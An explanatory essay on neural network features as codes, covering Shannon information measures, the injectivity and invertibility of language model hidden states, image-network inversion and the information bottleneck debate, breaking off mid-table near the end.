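# Neural network features as codes for input information

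## What it means to call a representation a code

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small, similar units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Engineers arrange units in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's input. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last one produces a score for each possible label, such as "leopard" or "elephant".

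Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the scores are useless. A learning algorithm repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, computes the error with a formula called the loss function, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In ordinary training, the loss function evaluates only the outputs, and nobody specifies what the layers between input and output should compute.

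A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations that the input produces in that layer, perhaps a few thousand numbers. People disagree about what such a representation consists of.

### Two views of what a network learns

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a narrative that he thinks large parts of the machine learning community share. It goes roughly like this:

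1. Networks now do things that only people used to be able to do, like classifying videos or writing fluent text.
2. People rely on concepts when they do these things. They see a picture as a set of objects, and they take a text to follow rules of grammar.
3. So a network that does the same things must have developed the same concepts.
4. Those concepts sit somewhere in the network's parts (which parts depends on whom you ask).

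Here, a concept is a way of sorting things that its holder can apply to new cases and use in tasks. It is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. By this standard, *smartphone* is a human concept today but was not one a century ago.

This can be called the concept view. It depends mostly on its third step, which is a guess about how tasks constrain their solutions. The step would follow if each task had only one good solution, or if all the good solutions shared the same intermediate ideas. Some researchers believe something close to this. Olah and colleagues argue that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts, and Freiesleben names them as perhaps the strongest proponents of a version of the view with one unit per concept. In a weaker version, the network still represents human concepts, but each concept is spread over many units.

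The code view starts from the loss function instead. A code is a mapping from inputs to representations, considered in terms of what a reader can recover from it and how many bits it uses. On this view, a layer's features (the properties of the input that its representation carries) are whatever encodes the input usefully for the training objective. Some of them may coincide with human concepts, but they need not, and a single unit may not be the right place to look for one. Freiesleben's first doubt about the narrative is similar. He asks whether networks do anything more than estimate conditional probabilities, which here means how likely each label is given the pixels. In earlier work, he and his co-authors argued that networks represent only conditional probabilities.

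Someone who holds the code view can still accept a human concept wherever an experiment finds one, so the two views are not exact opposites. They differ on what to expect before looking, and on how much evidence it should take to call a unit "the wheel detector". Freiesleben's position is in between. He thinks networks probably learn some human and some non-human concepts, and probably do not represent the human ones in individual units.

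### Measuring information in bits

To say how much of an input a representation carries, one needs a measure. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied it. The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to say which value X took:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. If the four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits per letter, because each letter would be harder to guess.

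An encoder is a rule that turns messages into signals, and a decoder is a rule that turns signals back into messages. For the four-letter source, Shannon encodes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. This code is lossless, meaning that the decoder can recover every letter. It uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, which equals the source's entropy, and no lossless code can use fewer. A lossy code gives some messages the same signal. If the encoder stops distinguishing C from D, the signal's entropy falls to 1.5 bits. The difference arises because the letter is C or D a quarter of the time, and the decoder then has one bit of uncertainty about which it was.

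In a network, the layers up to a given point act as the encoder. The decoder may be the remaining layers, a tool that a researcher builds, or something no one has built yet. A trained network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so, rounding aside, a layer loses information only by mapping different inputs to the same representation. A layer that never does this is injective, and it is lossless in principle however scrambled its activations look.

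Mutual information measures how much a representation Z tells a reader about X:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. Counting correct answers is a poor substitute, as Shannon showed with a line that carries 1,000 fair binary digits per second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. About 990 digits per second arrive correctly, but the line transmits only 919 bits per second, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong and is left with an average of 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each one. If the noise is so strong that the received digits are independent of the sent ones, half of them are still correct by chance, but the line transmits no information.

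Conditional mutual information is what Z adds for someone who already knows a third variable W:

I(X;Z|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|W,Z)

Take two units that both output the same fair bit. Each, alone, has 1 bit of mutual information with it. Given the first unit, the second adds 0 bits. (The opposite can happen too, and it matters more for what follows.)

Most tasks need only part of the information in the input. If Y is the target that the network has to predict, then Z is a sufficient statistic for Y when it keeps all of the input's information about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Suppose the task with Shannon's four letters is to tell whether the letter is an A. One binary digit, "A" or "not A", is sufficient. It keeps 1 bit of the original 1.75, and the rest isn't needed for the task. The information bottleneck, a principle that some theorists apply to deep learning, makes it an explicit objective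 to discard information about the input while keeping information about Y.

Layers can lose information about the input, but they can't add any. Let Z1 and Z2 be the representations in two successive layers, where the second layer gets its input only through the first. Then

I(X;Z2) ≤ I(X;Z1)

This is the data processing inequality, and its proof is short. The information that both layers jointly carry about X can be split up in either order:

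I(X;Z1) + I(X;Z2|Z1) = I(X;Z2) + I(X;Z1|Z2)

The second term on the left is zero, because Z2 is computed from Z1 alone and holds no news for anyone who has Z1. The second term on the right can't be negative. So I(X;Z1) is at least as large as I(X;Z2). Shannon proved a close relative of this: a device that recodes a source cannot raise its entropy, and leaves it unchanged if a second device can undo the recoding. (Where some connections skip a layer, the inequality applies to everything that gets past a given point, skipped signals included.)

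The inequality also holds for the target, so no layer has more information about the correct label than the pixels do. Any information a late layer of a good classifier has about leopards was already in the pixels, even though the layer seems to have much more to do with leopards than a grid of pixel values does. The layers change the form of that information, and therefore how hard it is to extract.

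### A network with two units

A small example shows the difference between the information in a whole layer and the information in each of its units. Each input is a picture with two properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Each property is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other, so the input has an entropy of 2 bits. The layer has two units. Unit 1 outputs the shape. Unit 2 outputs shape XOR colour ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. A single weighted sum followed by a threshold can't compute XOR from shape and colour, so a real network would need another layer before this one.

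| Input | Shape | Colour | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four inputs give four different pairs of activations, so the layer is injective and keeps both bits. Now try to read off the colour. If unit 1 outputs 1, the picture is a circle, and it may be red or blue with equal probability. If unit 2 outputs 1, the picture is a blue square or a red circle, and again the colour is a coin toss. The same goes for outputs of 0. Writing u1 and u2 for the two activations:

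- I(u1;colour) = 0
- I(u2;colour) = 0
- I(u1,u2;colour) = 1 bit

A simple decoder can recover colour from both activations by computing u1 XOR u2. Unit 2 alone provides no information about colour, but it provides one bit once unit 1 is known (I(u2;colour|u1) = 1).

A researcher who checked this layer one unit at a time for a unit that responds to red would find none, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores colour. Unit 2 carries 1 bit about the picture as a whole, namely whether its two properties match. "Matching" is more or less a human concept, and with only two bits almost any combination has a name. But real layers have thousands of units, and a combination of input properties there may well have no name in any language.

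### Where the coding view comes from

Shannon was working on telegraphs, telephones and television, and he deliberately set meaning aside. Messages often refer to things in the world, he wrote, but these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer only has to make sure that the receiver can tell which of the possible messages the sender chose. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* to Shannon's theory, Weaver pointed out that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. He added that the engineering problem may still have some bearing on meaning.

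Mutual information measures how well a layer's activations distinguish inputs, but not what those distinctions mean, which limits what it can show about neural networks. It stays the same under any reversible relabelling of the activations. If unit 2 in the example were replaced with one that outputs the colour, the information carried by the whole layer would not change. A high bit count therefore can't show whether a layer contains human concepts.

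Psychologists took up Shannon's measures quickly. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells and had people guess which of three colours each cell was, one cell at a time. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors. His six subjects made between 13 and 26, mostly where an edge began or changed direction. He estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits, out of a possible 6,340. The rest was redundancy, meaning the part of a signal that can be predicted from its other parts. Attneave proposed that a major function of perception is to remove some of this redundancy and describe the scene more compactly. He also considered the crudest alternative, a separate neuron for every state of the retina. He calculated that four million cones, each firing or not, have about 10^1,200,000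 possible states, so this scheme would need far more neurons than any brain could hold.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, hypothesized that sensory relays in the nervous system recode their input to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. He contrasted this with a "password" hypothesis, in which relays detect a few stimuli that matter to the animal, such as a small moving object for a frog, and discard the rest.

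Barlow's smallest example is close to the two-unit network above. Two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two leave it. Each fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four input states and 24 reversible ways to assign them to the four output states. Barlow's relay uses the assignment that needs the fewest impulses, in which the most common input state produces no impulses and the rarest makes both output fibres fire. If A and B are both fairly rare and B almost never fires without A, one output fibre has to fire exactly when only one of A and B fires. Barlow remarked that nobody could understand this XOR unit from its responses to either input alone.

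With two fair, independent bits, as in the shape-and-colour network, all four states are equally common, so each of the 24 codes uses the same number of impulses on average. Only 8 of them give one output to shape and the other to colour (counting inverted versions). In the other 16, one of the outputs is an XOR. Training may well favour some codes over others, so a trained network won't necessarily use an XOR two times out of three. If training favours the codes that separate shape and colour, something other than the preservation of information has to explain why.

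However, some work in the coding tradition emphasized single units. Barlow speculated in the same paper that, at the highest level, the activity of very few neurons, perhaps only one, might represent a whole sensory scene at any instant. In *Single Units and Sensation*, he later proposed five "dogmas", one of which was that the sensory system is organized to represent its input as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Using few active neurons can favor codes in which each unit stands for something fairly specific, though people may not have a name for it.

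Linsker's *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* brought the idea to artificial networks in the late 1980s. His principle, known as infomax, is that the connections into each layer should develop so that the layer's output conveys as much information as possible about its input, given processing noise and limits on the connections. Without noise or limits, every injective layer would reach the maximum, so the principle would not determine which code develops. When they are present, the layer can't convey everything, and in Linsker's simple models it encodes the properties that vary most relative to the noise. Inputs that occur often get a larger share of the output. When the inputs are bars at various positions and angles, units that respond to particular orientations can emerge, although orientation is not part of the principle.

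Infomax scores a layer by how much information it preserves about its input. The classifier at the start of this section is instead trained to produce correct labels, and a layer could support that while losing most of the information in the image.

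## How much of the input can be recovered from a network's activations

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the layers of the usual kind of language model almost surely lose none of the input text, at least with exact arithmetic. This may be surprising, because a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which usually takes much less information than the preceding text contains. Its layers might therefore be expected to lose most of the text, as a classifier's layers could lose most of an image.

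### The injectivity theorem

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They replace each token of the prompt with a vector, called its embedding, and add another vector for the token's position. A stack of blocks then updates the vector at every position. In each block, attention heads mix in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The model computes its prediction only from the vector at the last position after the last block, called the last-token state.

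Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state that prompt s produces in a model with parameters θ (the list of all its weights). Two different prompts s and s′ collide if r(s; θ) = r(s′; θ). By the theorem, if the initial parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and gradient descent then runs for any finite number of steps, the probability that any two prompts collide is zero.

This is surprising because parts of a transformer merge different inputs. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts a vector's mean, so adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the output. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and their vectors are isolated points in a huge space. Two prompts would give the same activations only if these points fell exactly where the network merges inputs.

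The first of the proof's three steps shows that r(s; θ) is a real-analytic function of θ, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and exponentials are real-analytic, as is division by something that is never zero, and any composition of real-analytic functions is also real-analytic. A transformer consists entirely of these operations and its activation function, so r(s; θ) is real-analytic in θ provided the activation function is real-analytic.

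Next, fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The proof shows that h is not zero everywhere by constructing one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, the proof switches off all the blocks, so that the last state is just an embedding plus a position vector, and chooses these vectors so that the last states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier on, it sets one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also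 has measure zero, so randomly chosen initial parameters avoid all collisions with probability 1.

For example, a toy network with a single weight w might output wx + x² for an input x. Inputs 1 and 2 then give w + 1 and 2w + 4, which are equal only if w = −3, and a random weight has zero probability of being exactly −3. If the output is instead max(0, wx), which uses the popular activation function ReLU, both inputs give 0 whenever w is negative, which is half of all possible weights. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it isn't real-analytic and the argument doesn't apply.

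With probability one, training for a finite number of steps doesn't move the parameters into the collision set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The result could fail only if a step mapped a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume, as rounding every weight to the nearest integer would. The Jacobian determinant of the step measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near θ. This determinant is also real-analytic, and it is nonzero somewhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally reversible, so it can't reduce a region to zero volume. The parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution after one step, and by repetition after any finite number of steps, regardless of the order of the training data.

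Most of the assumptions are mild. The vocabulary and the prompt length must be finite, each block needs at least one attention head, the loss must be the standard one, and the step sizes must lie between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions of 18 language models, and all were real-analytic. A larger limitation is that their theorem covers plain gradient descent, on the full data or in batches, while most large models are trained with Adam, a variant that rescales each weight's steps using its past gradients.

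An engineer could also create exceptions on purpose. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves every state unchanged. Giving two positions the same vector can have a similar effect, depending on the other weights. Quantisation, which rounds numbers to a small set of allowed values, isn't analytic either.

### Searching for collisions

The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are. In the toy network, a weight of −2.999 separates inputs 1 and 2 by only 0.001. So Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, making about 5 billion comparisons per model. They found no collisions in any layer across six kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1.

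The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. The threshold for a collision was about 0.000001. The distance also grew with depth in the other models. The closest pairs that the researchers inspected were near-duplicates, typically two copies of a code snippet, one with extra line breaks at the end.

No such search can cover much of the space, since one-token prompts alone form over 34 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B. The researchers therefore also searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

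Another of their tests reveals more about what a model keeps. They took 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The next token is "dog" regardless of the passage, so a model that kept only what it needed for this prediction could give all 10,000 prompts the same final state. In the three models they tested, no two prompts had the same final state, and the closest two states were between 3.5 and 18.9 apart, depending on the model.

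### Getting the text back

An injective map has an inverse, but computing it may be infeasible. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^47 ten-token prompts, which is too many to try.

The problem is much easier with the states at every position, not just the last. In a decoder-only model, the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one can run the model on each possible first token until the first state matches, keep that token, and repeat for the next position. Ten tokens now take at most about 500,000 trials. Nikolaou and colleagues call their version of this procedure SipIt, and use gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It exactly recovered all of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. Their theorem implies that the last state alone also determines the prompt, but they left open how to recover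 the prompt efficiently from that state.

Even with all the hidden states, how much of the input can be recovered depends on the method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used gradient descent to recover prompts from the states of the smallest GPT-2. For each position, they started with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding, ran the model, and repeatedly adjusted the vector to bring the resulting state closer to the target state. They then tested the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vector one by one. With up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts, taking 27.5 seconds per token.

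They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but they had also doubled the steps. In a separate test with the number of candidates fixed at 2,000, the method reached about 84% with 2,000 steps, so both changes probably helped. And 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so at that setting the method can come close to brute force. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered every one at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower setting of the gradient method recovered 96% at about 31 seconds.

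The errors were mostly on common words. Of 542 wrong tokens in the 66.9% run, 417 were tokens that begin a word, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski's explanation is that such tokens are crowded together in the embedding space, so a small error in the vector is enough to select a neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover. An attacker can also tell when recovery has failed, because a wrong token produces states that don't match the targets, and the mismatch carries over to every later position. These results are for short English prompts and a small model, and they assume the attacker has the model's weights.

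Much less of the input can be recovered from the last token's state alone. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a language model and trained a second network, a decoder, to regenerate the whole prompt from that state. For two existing models, a Llama with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen with 0.6 billion, the decoder got about 35% of tokens right when the prompt had 16 tokens and 11–13% when it had 64. At 512 tokens it got 5–6%, barely better than the 4.67% that decoders got for Badger's own untrained networks.

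A single vector can hold more recoverable information than this. When Badger trained a transformer to regenerate its input, it got 43% of tokens right on 512-token prompts, and a masked mixer (an alternative to the transformer) got 92%. When the same two architectures were trained to predict the next token, only 5.0% and 5.5% of the input tokens could be recovered. Badger concludes that the states of ordinary language models contain little information about the input.

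This apparent contradiction of the injectivity theorem comes mostly from different uses of the word "information". Badger accepts that, over any finite dataset, practically all language models give each input its own state. But he calls a model invertible only if somebody can find the inverse with a realistic amount of computation, which he sets at about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor. His experiments measure what particular decoders learned to extract within such a budget. A better decoder might extract more, but how much more is unknown.

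### Images

The theorem doesn't apply to the image classifiers that much of the earlier work studied. In a convolutional network, each unit in a layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. Many such networks use two operations that can give the same output for different inputs: ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, and pooling, which may keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations.

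In an early study of what a network's layers preserve, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) took a photograph's representation in a given layer and searched for an image that would produce nearly the same one. Reconstructions from early layers had almost photographic detail, while those from deeper layers kept the content but left its exact arrangement uncertain. As Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) point out in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, such a reconstruction combines the effects of all the layers up to the one being inverted, and it also reflects the method's assumptions about what natural images look like.

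Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed, with a network called i-RevNet, that a good classifier doesn't have to discard any information about the image before its final step. Each block of i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of layers. Since b is in the output, one can compute F(b) and subtract it to recover a, even if F gives the same output for different inputs. i-RevNet also rearranges numbers where other networks would drop some to shrink the image. It loses information only at the end, when it computes the class scores. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it was about as accurate as comparable networks that can't be inverted. Ordinary classifiers may still discard information earlier.

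To find out how much they do lose, Spiridonov and colleagues looked at one layer at a time in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they collected the patches that its units read, one from each of 48,000 images, along with the activations that each patch produces. On 40,000 of these they fitted a linear decoder, which predicts every number in the patch as a weighted sum of the activations. They tested it on the other 8,000 with

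R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, R² dropped sharply with depth among the layers that take input from more than one position at a time, from close to 1.0 in the first of these layers to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. The number of directions of variation in the input, relative to the number of units available to encode it, predicted R² better than depth did. Four layers of ResNet50 have the same shape, with 1,152 numbers in and 128 out, but they scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer that scored 0.85 had about 3.5 directions of input variation per unit, while the others had about 7.

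Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the architecture. To estimate the contribution of training, the researchers gave each layer random weights and decoded the same patches again. Averaged over each network's layers, recoverability was slightly lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of 13 networks (the nine, plus four trained on smaller images). The differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, but small averages can hide larger effects that cancel out. Copying only the directions that the trained weights respond to onto random weights raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying only how strongly the weights respond along each direction, or only how often each unit is active, lowered it in all 13.

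Each of these scores measures how well a layer's own input can be recovered, so a late layer can score well even if its input has already lost most of the image. The last layer of the network VGG16 scored 0.98 after training to distinguish 10 classes and 0.75 after training on 100, and random weights gave nearly the same gap between the two versions on average. The gap apparently comes from the layer's input, perhaps because the 10-class input varies less and is easier to reconstruct.

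R² also depends on the decoder. The earlier network with two units, one for shape and one for shape XOR colour, keeps both bits of its input, but a linear decoder would reconstruct the shape perfectly and the colour not at all, giving an R² of 0.5. Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders kept recovering more from the layers that compress their input, and they treat their figures for those layers as lower bounds.

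### What follows if nothing is lost

If the map from prompts X to last-token states Z is injective, then H(X|Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(X), so the state contains all the information in the prompt. Any property Y that the prompt determines then also has H(Y|Z) = 0, because someone who knows Z could in principle work out X, and from X work out Y. Such properties include the prompt's language, whether it asks a question, and whether its number of letters is prime.

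This is also true before training, because the second step of the proof applies to random weights. An untrained transformer's state already determines the sentiment of a film review, and in that sense contains it. If a feature is any property of the input that the representation carries, then every property of the prompt is a feature of every such network. The presence of some information is therefore not enough to establish what a network represents or to choose between the concept view and the code view.

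Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe (a small model trained to predict a property from a representation) fails, the failure isn't due to missing information. They are right, given their assumptions. But then a probe's success shows only that the information is in a form the probe can read, not that training put it there.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store each activation with a fixed number of bits, and this puts a hard limit on the number of different states. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 32 bits each makes 131,072 bits. Picking one token out of its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond roughly 7,700 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must collide, and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, and ordinary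 text needs fewer bits per token, so its limit is further away. A search through 100,000 prompts would have little chance of finding such a collision. (The smallest GPT-2 doesn't have this problem. Its state has 24,576 bits, and its longest prompts need about 16,000.)

Moderate rounding does little damage in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. They write that the smallest distance between final states more than doubled. This is true at 8 bits, but at 4 bits their figures show increases of only about 80% for Llama and 50% for Mistral.

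Rounding the activations is a more direct test, since the activations are what the reader gets. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations. It found a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers, even though distances grow with depth in the other experiments. This may be because the activations themselves also get larger, so the 16 values available at 4 bits have to cover a wider range.

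Noise has a similar effect to rounding. SipIt still recovers the exact text if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that competing tokens would produce. With a larger error, a wrong token may fit better than the right one. When the states are noisy, H(X|Z) is generally above zero, and two prompts whose states are 0.001 apart may be impossible to tell apart even though the noiseless map is injective. The distances between states then determine how much information the noisy states carry about the input, so a layer can compress its input by moving some states closer together.

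## What training discards according to the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a theory about which differences between inputs a good representation should ignore. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999 as a method for extracting the information in one variable that is relevant to another. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied it to the layers of neural networks. Two years later, Tishby and another colleague reported observing networks discard irrelevant information during training. Much of the dispute that followed was about how to measure information in a network.

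### The objective

Many different layers are sufficient statistics for a target Y, including one that just copies the input. The bottleneck method starts from the sufficient statistic that carries the least information about the input:

minimise I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

This is usually too strict, because almost any detail of an image may shift the label probabilities a little, and then the layer has to keep nearly everything. So the method also allows Z to lose some information about Y, and charges β for each bit lost:

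minimise I(X;Z) + β[I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)]

I(X;Y) depends only on the task, so it doesn't affect which layer is best. Dropping it gives the usual form of the objective:

minimise I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The earlier pictures each have one bit of shape and one bit of colour. In this example, the target is the shape and β = 2.

| What the layer keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
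| Only shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower scores are better, so the layer should keep only the shape when β is above 1. When β is below 1, the penalty for keeping information about the target exceeds the reward, so the layer should keep nothing. Keeping both bits gives the same score whether the units output shape and colour or shape and shape XOR colour. The objective therefore determines which information the layer should keep and how much of it, but not how to divide it among units.

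In general, the best encoder satisfies

p(z|x) = [p(z) / N(x)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the label probabilities given z differ from those given x, and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The encoder can be random, and it sends x mostly to values of z that predict roughly what x predicts. If two inputs have identical label probabilities, like a red square and a blue square when only shape matters, the encoder treats them identically, so they can't be told apart using Z.

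With the information bottleneck, the code view predicts that a network will group inputs by the outputs they make likely, whether or not people have a name for the group. If people chose the labels, a fully compressed layer would keep only human categories like "leopard". In a language model, the groups would consist of passages with the same likely continuations, and many of these groups may have no name.

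### Fitting, then compressing

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. In the example above, a copy of the picture is at (2, 1), the shape alone is at (1, 1), and an empty layer is at (0, 0). The best achievable points form a curve that rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then stays flat. By the data processing inequality, a layer can't be further right or higher up than the layers before it.

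They also argued that a network must compress its input to generalise, that is, to predict well on inputs outside the training data. With only n training examples, a layer may seem to carry more information about the label than it does. For a fixed number of labels, the error is at most of the order of K/√n, where K ≈ 2^I(X;Z) is roughly the number of different codes that the layer uses. A layer that keeps 12 bits uses about 4,096 codes, while one that keeps 1 bit uses 2. But this is a worst-case bound, so a network can still generalise well when K is large. i-RevNet, for instance, classifies well without discarding anything before its final step.

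In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked networks through the information plane during training. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, and a rule with very little randomness assigned each pattern one of two labels. The networks' layers had between 2 and 12 units and used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that flattens out near −1 and 1. To estimate information, they divided the range of each activation into 30 equal bins and treated values in the same bin as identical. They repeated the experiment with 50 sets of random starting weights.

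In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, their estimated information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the average step was small compared with the variation between batches, so the weights wandered almost at random. They believed that this wandering removes information that isn't needed to keep the training error low, and that the resulting compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained networks on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed a significant amount of information about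 the label.

The 50 networks ended up at nearly the same points in the plane, and the incoming weights of different units in a layer were almost uncorrelated. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby inferred that a huge number of different networks perform about equally well, and that trying to interpret single units in them can therefore be meaningless. The second inference goes further than the evidence, because a layer with separate units for shape and colour occupies the same point in the plane as one with an XOR unit but is much easier to interpret.

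### Does compression depend on the activation function?

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) disputed that training generally has two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that random gradient steps cause compression.

Saxe et al. (2018) found that tanh networks compressed but ReLU networks didn't, although the ReLU networks still generalised well. A tanh unit saturates: once its weights are large, most of its activations are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the same few bins. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations can keep spreading out. They also trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the variation between batches, and still reproduced the original compression results.

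Another of their experiments supports a weaker version of the theory. When only part of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. This happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and the layers' total information about the input could keep increasing.

Later results conflicted. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adapt to the range of the activations and found compression even without saturation. The amount varied widely between random starting weights, and only compression of the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *Visualizing Information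 Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) again reported both phases, and noted that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had rejected the estimation method behind the ReLU result.

### Why the exact mutual information can't fall

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained why so much depends on the estimator. In a network like the original tanh one, the quantity that everyone was trying to estimate doesn't change during training:

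1. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X). Without any random elements, the network gives each input exactly one representation. H(Z|X) is then zero, and I(X;Z) = H(Z).
2. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, such as the 4,096 patterns. Since tanh is strictly increasing, it never sends two different numbers to the same number. The weighted sums that go into it can coincide for two patterns, but only for a negligible set of weights. So the layer is injective, and H(Z) = H(X).
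3. If the 4,096 patterns are equally likely, H(X) is 12 bits. Every layer therefore has 12 bits of information about the input, before and after training. This includes a layer with two units, because real-valued activations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.
4. If the input varies continuously, the value is infinite instead. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many binary digits, and a smoothly responding layer can pass on arbitrarily many of them.

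The decline that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted therefore can't have been a decline in I(X;Z). When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the estimate with smaller bins, the curves approached a constant 12 bits. (This doesn't apply to ReLU networks, which can merge inputs.)

Binning replaces I(X;Z) with the entropy of the binned activations, which depends on how tightly the activations cluster. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering with a single unit that computes tanh(wx + b). It receives the input −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate 3 from the others. During training, w grows from zero, and b ends up at about −2.3w. The activations at two values of w are then:

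| Input | Label | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
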